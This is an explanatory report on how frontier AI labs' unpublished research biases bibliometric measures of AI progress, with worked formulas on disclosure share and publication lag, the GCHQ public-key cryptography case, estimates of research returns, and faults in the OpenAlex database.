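# Unpublished frontier lab research and paper-based measures of AI progress

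## What paper counts measure and what frontier labs leave unpublished

Bibliometric measures are statistics built from publication records, such as how many papers a country produced in a year, how many people signed them, or how often later papers cite them. Governments, economists and journalists use these numbers to judge how much research on artificial intelligence (AI) is going on, how fast the field advances and who leads it. This is especially difficult for AI because the strongest models come from a small group of frontier labs, companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs now publish little about how they build their models, and a count of papers cannot include unpublished work.

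The difficulty of measuring company research by counting papers is older than AI. *Bibliometric Indicators and Analysis of Research Systems* (Okubo, 1997), an OECD working paper, traces the method to a 1917 statistical history of comparative anatomy and sets out its premise, that research produces knowledge and the scientific literature is the form that knowledge takes. Dalarna University's *What is bibliometrics?* similarly says that most findings eventually appear as articles in academic journals. This is roughly true for university physicists, whose careers depend on publishing, but often not for companies. Okubo observes that industrial laboratories publish late to protect their discoveries, and in abridged form, with a deliberately limited view of what the research is for. Statistics Poland's glossary, *Terms used in official statistics*, lists most industrial research, along with military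 research, as a field whose results are not published.

### Effort, results and rank

Paper counts do three jobs, and missing papers do different damage in each.

One use of paper counts is to estimate research effort. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses them to estimate what the world spends on AI software research. It starts from about 20,000 unique authors on machine-learning papers in 2019, assumes 50,000 researchers today, and multiplies by a salary of $100,000 to get roughly $5 billion a year. The model's default is $10 billion, with a range of a factor of five either way. The figure of 50,000 researchers is a ballpark assumption that publication records could not have supplied.

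It is possible to measure effort without papers at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) builds the growth rate of research effort from three inputs: human researchers (L), computing power for experiments (E), and computing power for running existing models as research tools (K). Each input's growth rate g counts in proportion to its share S of research spending:

g(effort) = S(L)·g(L) + S(E)·g(E) + S(K)·g(K)

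On this definition, a lab that spends most of its budget on experiments and doubles them has greatly increased its effort, even if it hires no one and publishes nothing. The reverse can also happen. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites evidence that authors' use of language models is associated with 36% higher monthly output on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, and with 53% and 60% higher output on the servers for biology and social science. If even part of that association is causal, the number of papers can rise without any increase in effort.

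Paper counts also serve as a proxy for results. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) compares several decades of AI papers and patents with scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years. The paper explains this pace with a production function from economics, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), in which Y is research output, K the stock of computing power, L the number of researchers and A their productivity. It estimates α at 0.20 from payroll data for research organisations. Computing power doubles about every two years, so if the number of researchers held constant, output would double about every ten years, after five doublings of K.

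Benchmark measures grew much faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. This was true even of computer chess ratings, which go back well before the modern AI era. Secrecy therefore cannot fully explain the gap between papers and performance, and papers would be an imperfect measure of results even if every lab published everything. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest other causes, including growth in AI's share of all computing power and more efficient software, which helps benchmark scores more than it helps anyone write a paper.

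Measured growth also depends on which papers are counted. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) reports that AI preprints on arXiv grew tenfold every six years, which means they doubled in under two years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, counts roughly 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, a rate that doubles the total in about eight years. The two figures cover different periods, but much of the arXiv growth presumably comes from researchers starting to post their work there.

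Paper counts are also used to rank countries and topics. In the AI Index, China had 17.8% of AI publications in 2024, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. Another 39.3% had no known country, so the ranking covers only about three papers in five. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,272 corporate and 3,140 academic papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. It found few corporate papers on governance or on risks after deployment, and concluded that companies gave these subjects low priority. That conclusion holds only if companies publish work on these subjects about as readily as their other work.

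Rankings also depend on how the analyst divides credit. If a paper has two authors in the United States and one in China, whole counting gives each country one paper, while fractional counting gives the United States two thirds of a paper and China one third. The choice matters little for companies. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) used whole counting on 66,175 publications and found that only 3.6% involved more than one of the companies it had selected.

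### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue a text. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and the adjustable strengths of the connections between them are called weights, or parameters. The network's layout is called its architecture. Nearly all current models use a version of the transformer, a 2017 Google design whose attention mechanism picks out which parts of the input matter most for the next step. A paper that fully described a model's architecture would give the number of parameters and every departure from the standard layout.

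The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that follow. Developers first collect text and other material, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful or useless content. A paper could list the sources, the filtering rules and the proportions of the data mixture. Pre-training then adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the filtered data better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Details worth reporting include the amount of data, the length of the run and the settings that kept it stable.

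Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish, and post-training makes it useful. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct proof or working code. Capability gains have come increasingly from this stage, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the choice of tasks and the design of rewards are now among the more valuable things a lab could disclose. Between rounds of post-training, developers evaluate the model on benchmarks and safety tests. Evaluation is the easiest step to write about without helping competitors, because they can learn very little from a score about how the developer reached it.

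### Training compute and algorithmic progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose that a year later a lab reaches the same performance with 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP because it has found better methods or better data. That saving is algorithmic progress. Its size, 6 divided by 2.1, or about 2.8, is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer using the old methods would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit. The example is based on an earlier estimate, quoted in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months,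 or falls by a factor of 2.83 a year and 8 over two years. According to the paper, time may be the wrong variable to measure this progress against. Training compute for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year over the same era, and some methods may help mainly at large scale, so part of the measured progress may come from more compute rather than new ideas.

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine, so *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) could track how much less computing it needed, from 2013 to 2024, to play at a given strength. For language models, algorithmic progress covers the whole training recipe, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) defines as algorithms and data together, so it includes better filters for web pages as well as better architectures. Outsiders can often estimate a model's training compute from its hardware, even when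 the developer doesn't publish the figure, but they have far less information about the recipe.

### The forms of disclosure and what databases record

Labs release information in several forms, and a bibliometric measure usually covers only some of them.

| Form | What it usually contains | Do publication databases record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | A method or finding that outside referees have checked | Yes |
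| Preprint | The same kind of text, online before or without review | Yes in broad catalogues, no in indexes limited to journals |
| Technical report | A developer's document on a new model, usually without peer review, which may or may not explain how the developer made it | Mainly when the developer also posts it as a preprint |
| System card | A model's tested behaviour, risks and safeguards | Rarely |
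| Blog post | An announcement, test scores, sometimes a research finding | Rarely |
| Code | Programs for training or running a model | Usually not; platforms such as GitHub host it |
| Weights | The trained parameters of the model | Usually not; platforms such as Hugging Face host them |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its maker keeps the data and training methods private. In 2025, it was more common for companies to keep the weights on their own servers and let users query the model through an interface. Stanford HAI records this arrangement for 45 of that year's 95 notable models.

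The databases cover more than they used to. Around 1981 the Science Citation Index, for decades the standard source, covered about 3,100 of the world's roughly 70,000 scientific journals. The AI Index now uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue that includes preprints, and its 2024 figures show about 124,000 AI publications in journals, 62,000 at conferences and 62,500 in preprint repositories. The OECD notes that the quantitative study of science now also covers data sets, web pages and social media. Most headline counts of AI research still leave these out.

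### Four meanings of "unpublished"

A lab may never disclose a result. For example, its staff might find a better way to filter training text and use it in the next model without telling anyone outside the lab. Later corrections to a database would not reveal the finding. Undisclosed results lower the lab's disclosure share, the fraction of its research results that reaches the public record in a given period.

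A lab may also disclose a result late. The publication lag is the time between a lab learning a result and the result becoming public, and a company can lengthen it by policy, as Google DeepMind has done. Outsiders cannot tell a delayed result from one that will never appear, so any count for a recent year is provisional.

A lab may also announce a result but withhold the method, as OpenAI did in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Such a report can raise the paper count by one even though other researchers learn almost nothing they could use. Withholding methods has become common. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of the most resource-intensive systems.

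Finally, the result may be public but in a place the databases miss, such as a blog post or a system card. A database can also contain a paper without linking it to the lab that produced it. When Cottier and colleagues searched OpenAlex for work from OpenAI, they found only 81 items. The catalogue included the company's paper on GPT-3, one of its best-known models, but did not link it to OpenAI. They added 82 more items by matching titles from the company's research page. These errors are easy to fix, and an analyst should rule them out before blaming secrecy.

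Even after the repair, OpenAI had the fewest publications of the 23 companies in the comparison, although it had the largest known training run. The AI Index shows a similar mismatch for companies in general. They produced 11.5% of AI papers with a known affiliation in 2024, but 91.6% of notable models in 2025. Much of that gap is to be expected, since most AI papers were never meant to contribute to a frontier model. The trend is harder to explain. The number of industry papers among the year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while industry's share of notable models kept rising. Anyone judging by citations would have wrongly concluded that companies were playing a smaller role at the front of the field.

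## Theory: how missing papers bias a measure of progress

A short formula shows when a count of papers can move in the opposite direction from the research behind it. Let R be the number of research results a lab produces in a year, and s its disclosure share. If each published result makes one paper, the number of papers that outsiders can count is

P = s × R

Anyone can look up P, but usually only the lab knows R and s. To get growth rates, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (ln P = ln s + ln R), and ask how fast each term changes over time. The rate of change of a logarithm is a growth rate, so

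g(P) = g(s) + g(R)

The growth rate of papers equals the growth rate of research plus the growth rate of the share of research that is published. This last rate is negative when labs become more secretive. The equation is exact for continuously compounded rates and approximate for small annual percentages.

Suppose a lab produces 1,000 results in one year and publishes 60% of them, or 600 papers. Five years later it produces 2,000 results and publishes 30%, which is again 600 papers. The paper count is flat because the lab's output doubled while the share it published halved. An analyst who saw only the count would conclude that the lab had stagnated.

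If the lab had published 30% of its results every year, its paper count would have risen from 300 to 600. A constant disclosure share s makes the counts too low, but their growth rate is still correct because s cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's.

In a whole field, s can fall even if no lab changes its policy. Suppose universities publish 90% of their results and companies publish 20%. If companies' share of research rises from 10% to 50%, the field's disclosure share drops from 83% to 55%. A survey of whether each organisation had become more secretive would find no change. A rise in the number of papers per result can also hide a fall in s, for example if language models help authors write up the same findings as more papers.

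### Four biases

The simplest bias is that a paper count understates the amount of research by a factor of 1/s, where s is the disclosure share. This bias is small if labs publish nearly everything, which is a strong assumption. Ranking labs correctly requires only that they have about the same disclosure share. If their shares differ, the ranking can easily be wrong. A lab that publishes 10% of its 1,000 results has 100 papers, while a lab that publishes half of its 300 results has 150 and ranks higher, despite doing less than a third as much research.

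When s changes, it biases the measured trend by g(s). This bias is small only if the disclosure share changes slowly compared with research itself. A longer series spreads the same change over more years. If s fell from 90% to 10%, this would take 22 percentage points a year off measured growth over ten years, but only 5.5 points a year over forty. The bias also matters less when research grows fast. According to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, frontier labs' total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If research grew that fast, a halving of s over five years would have little effect on the trend. In a field that grows by 10% a year, the same halving would turn growth into apparent decline.

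Papers give a distorted picture of a lab's mix of research topics when the lab publishes a larger share of its results on some topics than on others. Suppose a lab produces 100 results on pre-training and 100 on safety, and publishes 10 of the pre-training results and 80 of the safety results. Safety is then half of its research but 89% of its papers. This bias is small only if the lab publishes about the same share of its results on every topic. There is a commercial reason to doubt this, since a lab gains most by hiding the results that would most help its competitors. For the same reason, papers can understate the value of a lab's research. A lab that publishes half its findings but withholds the ones that save it the most computing power has disclosed much less than half of its progress.

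Publication delays bias a count of papers even if every result is eventually published. If the lag is constant and research grows steadily, this year's papers reflect an earlier, smaller volume of research. With a one-year lag, the count is about 23% too low if research grows by 30% a year, and two thirds too low if it triples every year. The measured growth rate is still correct in both cases, so a constant lag acts like a level bias.

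A lengthening lag also lowers measured growth. If the lag increases by three months every year, twelve months of publications cover only nine months of research, and true annual growth of 30% shows up as about 22%. Timing bias is small if the lag is stable and short compared with the time the field takes to change substantially.

### Public-key cryptography: a hidden record that later opened

Researchers can rarely compare a history written from papers with the secret record. Public-key cryptography is an exception. It lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, while only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Before it was invented, two people had to share a key by a secure route, such as a courier, before they could communicate secretly. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their method for agreeing on a key over an open line. In 1977, Ron Rivest,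 Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA algorithm.

In December 1997 GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, released a paper showing that its own staff had got there first. Its author, the cryptographer James Ellis, had died a few days earlier, as Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, reported. A textbook from O'Reilly lists the internal reports by Ellis and two colleagues, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, which give the following comparison:

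| Advance | Internal GCHQ report | Open publication | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| Essentially the RSA algorithm | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Essentially Diffie and Hellman's key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

These dates come from GCHQ, which benefits from them, and the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* presents the invention as GCHQ's claim. But Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim. According to The Aperiodical, GCHQ's director Robert Hannigan later published two of Ellis's papers from 1970.

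A history written in 1996 from published papers would have dated the discovery of public-key cryptography two to six years too late and credited the wrong people. Ellis, of GCHQ, wrote that he himself got the idea from an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had proposed that the receiver of a call add noise to the line so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise.

From December 1997 GCHQ released a series of six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Anyone counting papers by publication date could mistake these for a small burst of new research, although the oldest was 27 years old. The timing also had little to do with science. A GCHQ spokesman quoted in *NY Times on history of public key crypto* (1997), a repost of a newspaper report, attributed the release to a government-wide drive for openness.

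The paper-based history would still have been right about an important date, when the world could start using public-key cryptography. The result appeared in journals within a few years, and GCHQ's earlier work had no influence on the commercial cryptography that developed in the meantime because GCHQ kept it secret.

It is hard to say how often this happens. The GCHQ case is famous because outsiders rediscovered the result and the agency then opened its files. If neither had happened, the public would not know about it. Rediscovery was also relatively easy because the mathematics needed no special equipment. A training method whose benefits appear only on tens of thousands of chips is much harder for an outsider to find by accident.

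### What the bias does to estimates of research returns

Economists use paper and author counts for more than describing a field. They also put them into an idea production function, an equation that relates research effort to technological progress. Erdil and colleagues use a version from the economist Charles Jones:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, such as how efficiently a program uses computing power, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. I is research effort. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment, and it is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology improves, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. Doubling effort eventually doubles the level of technology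 if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

In steady growth the left-hand side is constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. That requires λ × g(I) = β × g(A), and therefore

r = g(A) / g(I)

The returns are the growth of technology divided by the growth of effort, and effort is hard to measure. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues use research spending divided by researchers' wages. For the chess engine Stockfish, they use the number of tests that its developers run on proposed changes each day. For their other four cases, which are computer vision, reinforcement learning and two older kinds of problem-solving software, they count the unique authors in OpenAlex's papers. They don't use the number of papers in any of the six cases. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use it for computer vision, reinforcement learning and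 language models.

Suppose technology and true research effort both grow by 30% a year, so the true returns to research are 1.0. If labs become more secretive and published effort grows by only 20%, the analyst divides 30 by 20 and gets 1.5. Research then looks more productive than it is, because the analyst misses some of the growth in effort. The published share of research effort needs to fall by only about 10% a year to produce this error, a rate that would halve it in seven years.

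The bias is reversed if the analyst measures effort correctly, say from payrolls, but measures technology by published results. Measured technology then grows by 20% and measured effort by 30%, so the estimated returns are 0.67.

| What the analyst takes from publications | Measured growth of technology | Measured growth of effort | Estimated returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |
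| Effort | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Technology | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |

The errors in the last row cancel only because the true returns are exactly one. If technology grew by 30% and effort by 20%, the true returns would be 1.5, but subtracting 10 percentage points from each would give an estimate of 2.0. If the true returns were below one, the estimate would be too low.

Author counts should be less biased than paper counts as labs become more secretive. A researcher who publishes one paper a year is still counted in full, even if the rest of the year's work stays inside the company. Author counts leave out researchers when whole teams stop publishing, or when labs hire people who never start publishing.

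### Why it matters whether returns exceed one

Confusing an r of 1.0 with an r of 1.5 matters more in AI than in most industries because AI systems may take over the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers the case in which they do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort is then proportional to software efficiency, so A can replace I in the equation, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is greater than one (equivalently, λ > β), each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below one, progress slows down, and if r is exactly one, progress continues at a steady rate.

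*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and starts with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster after roughly a year and a half. If λ and β were equal, every doubling would take 4.5 months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concludes from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

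The central estimates of r behind this calculation run from 1.2 to 1.9, so a small bias could bring the lowest down to the threshold of 1.0. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 1.0 if the publication record captured five sixths of the true growth in effort, and an estimate of 1.9 would do so if it captured a little over half. Two of the three 90% intervals already include values below 1.0.

### How much of the existing estimates could be secrecy?

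In the study by Erdil and colleagues, all four estimates that use author counts have a median above one: 1.08 for linear programming, 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning and 3.54 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. The estimate for Stockfish, which has a public log of tests, is 0.83. Missing authors would produce this pattern, but secrecy is probably not the main cause. The data for the four fields end between 2018 and 2022, before OpenAI withheld the methods behind GPT-4, and two of the fields have little to do with frontier labs.

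The estimation method matters at least as much. Dividing growth rates for Stockfish gives 2.4, almost three times the figure from a full statistical fit, because the engine's development was not in steady growth. But sudden changes in publication policy can bias a full fit. Erdil and colleagues warn that a change in patent law can change the number of patents without any change in research. The fitted λ is then too low, because technology does not seem to respond to effort. A lab that abruptly stopped publishing would presumably have the same effect on a fit that used papers, lowering the estimated returns.

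The direction of the bias also depends on whose work is missing. Chan and colleagues note that leaving people out avoids bias only if their numbers grow at the same rate as those of the people counted, which is equivalent to s being constant. Frontier labs have grown faster than academia, so a measure that misses the labs understates the growth of effort and overstates returns. A measure built only from the labs is biased in the opposite direction. Ho and Whitfill note that OpenAI draws on academic research, and that including academia would probably lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimated returns.

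They nevertheless try a measure based on a single lab, using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. They estimate continuous annual growth rates of 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. Compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, so research effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives returns of about 0.96. The paper-based estimate for language models was well above one.

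This looks like a real-life version of the fall from 1.5 to 1.0, but unpublished work could explain only part of it. The ratio would be about 1.3 with staff as the only input, and adding compute takes it below one. A count of papers or authors would omit compute even if every lab published everything. The periods also differ. Ho and Whitfill add that if AI researchers multiplied while the compute for their experiments stayed fixed, only about a third of r should be compared with one. On that assumption, all their estimates fall below one, including the paper-based ones.

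Other economists have stopped using papers to measure research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled data on research labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the returns exactly one.

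Its model is more detailed than the simple threshold, and shows how an error in r would affect a judgement about current progress. If r is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration when each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate for recent models is 9%, from a survey of Anthropic engineers that probably exaggerates the benefit. If r were 1.5, the threshold would drop to about 10%, and the same 9% estimate would put the labs almost at self-sustaining acceleration.

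The assumption that effort triples each year may be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Staff lists and author counts would not record this research effort, and the paper found no public data on what labs spend on it.

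## Publication records of the frontier labs and the rankings built on them

OpenAI published 64 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, about as many as Carnegie Mellon University produces in five months. Both figures come from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, for which Ilan Strauss and three colleagues collected 9,439 papers from five companies and six American universities. In the formula P = s × R, this count gives P, the number of papers each lab published. It can't give the disclosure share s, but it shows how much any paper-based measure depends on the labs.

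### What the labs published

Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for papers whose title or abstract contained terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". They applied fractional counting to both papers and citations, which reduced the paper count from 9,439 to 5,105 because much of the credit went to co-authors at other institutions.

| Institution | Papers | Citations per paper | Citations |
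|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 | 11,973 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 | 8,127 |
| **Five companies** | **1,527** | **78** | **119,845** |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 19 | 17,030 |
| Stanford | 828 | 24 | 19,701 |
| MIT | 607 | 20 | 12,276 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 30 | 13,010 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 23 | 9,705 |
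| New York University | 411 | 17 | 7,136 |
| **Six universities** | **3,578** | **22** | **78,858** |

Strauss and colleagues also report smaller totals of 1,272 corporate and 3,140 academic papers. These apparently exclude papers on safety and reliability, because adding the 255 corporate and 438 academic papers on those subjects gives the larger totals of 1,527 and 3,578.

The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies, but the companies received 50% more citations. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 2.5% of the papers in the table and 13% of the citations. Choice of topic doesn't explain the companies' advantage. In a regression that controlled for topic, a company paper had around a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with at most 2% for a university paper.

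The Google DeepMind row counts all Google and DeepMind papers that matched the search terms, so it presumably includes many by people who never worked on a frontier model. A count of papers from the teams that build Gemini, Google's main family of models, would be much smaller.

### Faults in the database

OpenAlex listed no papers under Anthropic's name. An analyst who relied on the catalogue alone would have concluded that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, did no research. OpenAlex includes most preprints on arXiv, where Anthropic's researchers post some of their work, so the papers were probably there but not linked to the company. Cottier and colleagues had run into the same problem with OpenAI two years earlier.

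Strauss and colleagues filled this gap by collecting papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, but this made the companies harder to compare. They counted all research on these two websites as generative AI research, including research blog posts but not system cards or product announcements. Papers from Google and Microsoft counted only if they contained one of the search terms. The researchers warn that their sample probably understates corporate research because they didn't collect papers from Meta's website.

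Meta and OpenAI therefore each have 64 papers in the table, but a ranking that places them level is wrong about at least one of them. OpenAI's count is low even after a search of its website, while Meta's is low partly because nobody searched its website. Cottier and colleagues had counted Meta among the three companies that led in citations, large training runs and technical innovations.

A single paper missing from the data had an even larger effect. In 2022 OpenAI published its work on InstructGPT, a language model that it trained with human feedback to follow instructions. The paper had about 13,000 citations, more than MIT's 607 papers combined, and all of its authors worked at OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues found only an earlier version, which had a different title and no citation count. Including the full paper would raise OpenAI's citations by 73%, from 17,709 to about 30,700, and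 its average per paper from 278 to about 470.

The error hardly changes paper counts, but it matters for citation counts because a few papers receive most of the citations. Clerical mistakes can therefore most distort the measures that give the labs their proper weight.

The number of OpenAI's publications depends on how they are counted. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) reviews 180 publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote, almost three times as many as the 64 in the table. It goes back to at least 2018, gives OpenAI full credit for joint papers and includes system cards. Neither number is wrong, but comparing the lower figure for an early year with the higher one for a later year would falsely suggest a boom in publishing.

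### The fall between 2023 and 2024

Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, the largest drop of any institution in the sample except Meta, whose figures are unreliable. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington also published notably fewer. Strauss and colleagues call this some evidence of a broad decline. They suggest two causes for Google DeepMind's drop: the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons, as journalists have reported, and it has changed from a pure research lab into the one that makes the Gemini products.

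The fall at the universities is hard to believe, because research on language models was booming in 2024 and academics had no obvious reason to stop publishing it. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected the preprints in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, from 2021 to 2025. They used a language model to classify the authors' employers, and it agreed with a human check on 93 of 100 papers.

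| Year | All cs.AI preprints | Universities only | Companies only | Both | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 5,241 | 729 | 2,528 | 4,021 |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 6,358 | 822 | 3,186 | 4,438 |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 9,784 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 6,221 |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 15,027 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 9,720 |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 18,335 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 16,462 |

In 2024, preprints from universities alone rose by 54%, while three leading American universities appear to have written fewer papers about language models.

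A fault in OpenAlex could produce that result. Strauss and colleagues searched by institution, so their data omitted papers with no institution in their records. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined more than 13 million journal articles and found that 95% of those published in 2023 had institution data, compared with 61% of those published in 2025. The drop began with articles published in 2024. Jahn attributes it mainly to publishers that don't pass on their authors' affiliations, and partly to technical problems at OpenAlex. A drop of that size would cut an institution's apparent output by more than a third even if its researchers published as much as before.

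This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Jahn studied journals, while AI researchers publish mainly at conferences and as preprints. Jahn also used a September 2025 version of the catalogue, several months after Strauss and colleagues finished their study. But the problem did affect AI papers. Stanford HAI found that the share of AI papers with no known country jumped to 39.3% in 2024, and attributed this to changes in the metadata.

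Late indexing is a simpler but probably weaker explanation. Papers from the last weeks of 2024 may not have reached the catalogue by the following spring, but papers from January to October should have. A delay of a few months would slightly reduce the 2024 total but would not cause a steep fall.

None of these faults easily explains why Google DeepMind fell furthest. Gaps in the catalogue should affect universities at least as much as companies, and perhaps more, since academics write more for the journals with the worst records. Universities can therefore serve as a rough control group. If their decline measures the fault in the data, Google DeepMind's additional decline needs an explanation from inside the company. A general decline in company publishing doesn't explain it either, because preprints written only by company staff rose by 56% in 2024 and by 36% in 2025.

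Maganur and Kejriwal also give a higher figure for 2024, a 105% rise in company-only papers, which they got by assigning the unknown papers to sectors. That estimate rests on a manual check of 50 unknown papers a year. Their percentages imply that three of the 50 came from companies in 2023 and seven in 2024. Those four extra papers account for most of the difference between 56% and 105%, so the lower figure is safer.

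Google DeepMind's turn to products and its reported secrecy are compatible explanations. A researcher who moves from an open project to Gemini may still discover better ways to train a model, but those discoveries are now commercially valuable and much less likely to appear in a paper, so R stays the same and s falls. The turn to products would reduce R only if the people who moved stopped doing research. Yearly paper counts can't distinguish a fall in R from a fall in s, but they support the view that something changed at Google DeepMind in particular.

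### What a complete silence would do to the totals

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together published 1,095 papers in five and a quarter years, or about 209 a year. If all three had stopped publishing at the end of 2023, arXiv's cs.AI category would have grown by 50.4% in 2024 instead of 51.3%, assuming that all their papers would otherwise have gone there.

Fractional counting lowers the labs' paper counts. If each paper is counted in full, the five companies in the sample have about 2,540 papers, or 484 a year. That yearly figure is only 1.5% of the number of preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal collected for 2024, and less than 0.2% of the 258,000 AI publications in the AI Index for that year.

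These percentages are rough because the samples differ. Many papers on language models appear in arXiv's categories for machine learning or computational linguistics but not in cs.AI. Some of the labs' publications are blog posts, which arXiv doesn't hold. The search terms also exclude company research on robotics, vision and other subjects. But the labs' output would have to be many times larger for its disappearance to be noticeable in a total that grew by 11,214 papers in one year.

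A total count of AI papers therefore changes little when the labs withhold research, because their papers would be only a small share of the total even if they published everything. If the three labs published only a tenth of their results, about 1,900 potential papers a year would be missing, but cs.AI would still contain roughly 95% of all the results that belonged in it. The field's disclosure share looks excellent by this measure, which counts a new way to train frontier models the same as any other preprint.

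Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 21% of the papers from the eleven institutions in the sample, but 48% of the citations. Their shares of the whole AI literature would be much smaller, because it includes thousands of other institutions. Leaving them out would still noticeably change the list of most-cited papers. Stanford HAI found that Google contributed to seven of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, tied with Stanford University for the most.

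Companies have retreated less from that list than the headline figures suggest. The fall from 19 industry papers in 2022 to six in 2024 counts only papers that companies wrote without universities. Google alone had seven papers in 2024, so at least one must have had authors from outside industry. Microsoft had another five. Some of the apparent retreat could be a move towards joint papers. The list also changes as citations accumulate, so the latest year is the least reliable.

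Citation counts also miss any method that a lab has not published. If a university group later finds the same method and publishes it, that group gets the citations, just as Diffie and Hellman got the credit for public-key cryptography. A citation-weighted count would then show research moving from companies to universities, even though a company found the method first.

### Whose innovations the largest models used

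A more direct measure of a lab's contribution is what other developers adopted. Cottier and colleagues did this in 2023 for the ten largest language models whose makers had documented them. They took a list of technical innovations from a survey of the field, traced each to the paper that introduced it, and checked which of the ten models used it.

Google's innovations, not counting DeepMind's, were the most widely used. They included the transformer and layer normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network within a stable range. OpenAI came second, with about a third as many adoptions. Its contributions included prompting a model with a few examples of a task. They also included instruction tuning, the subject of the InstructGPT paper, which was later missing from the data of Strauss and colleagues. Meta and DeepMind followed.

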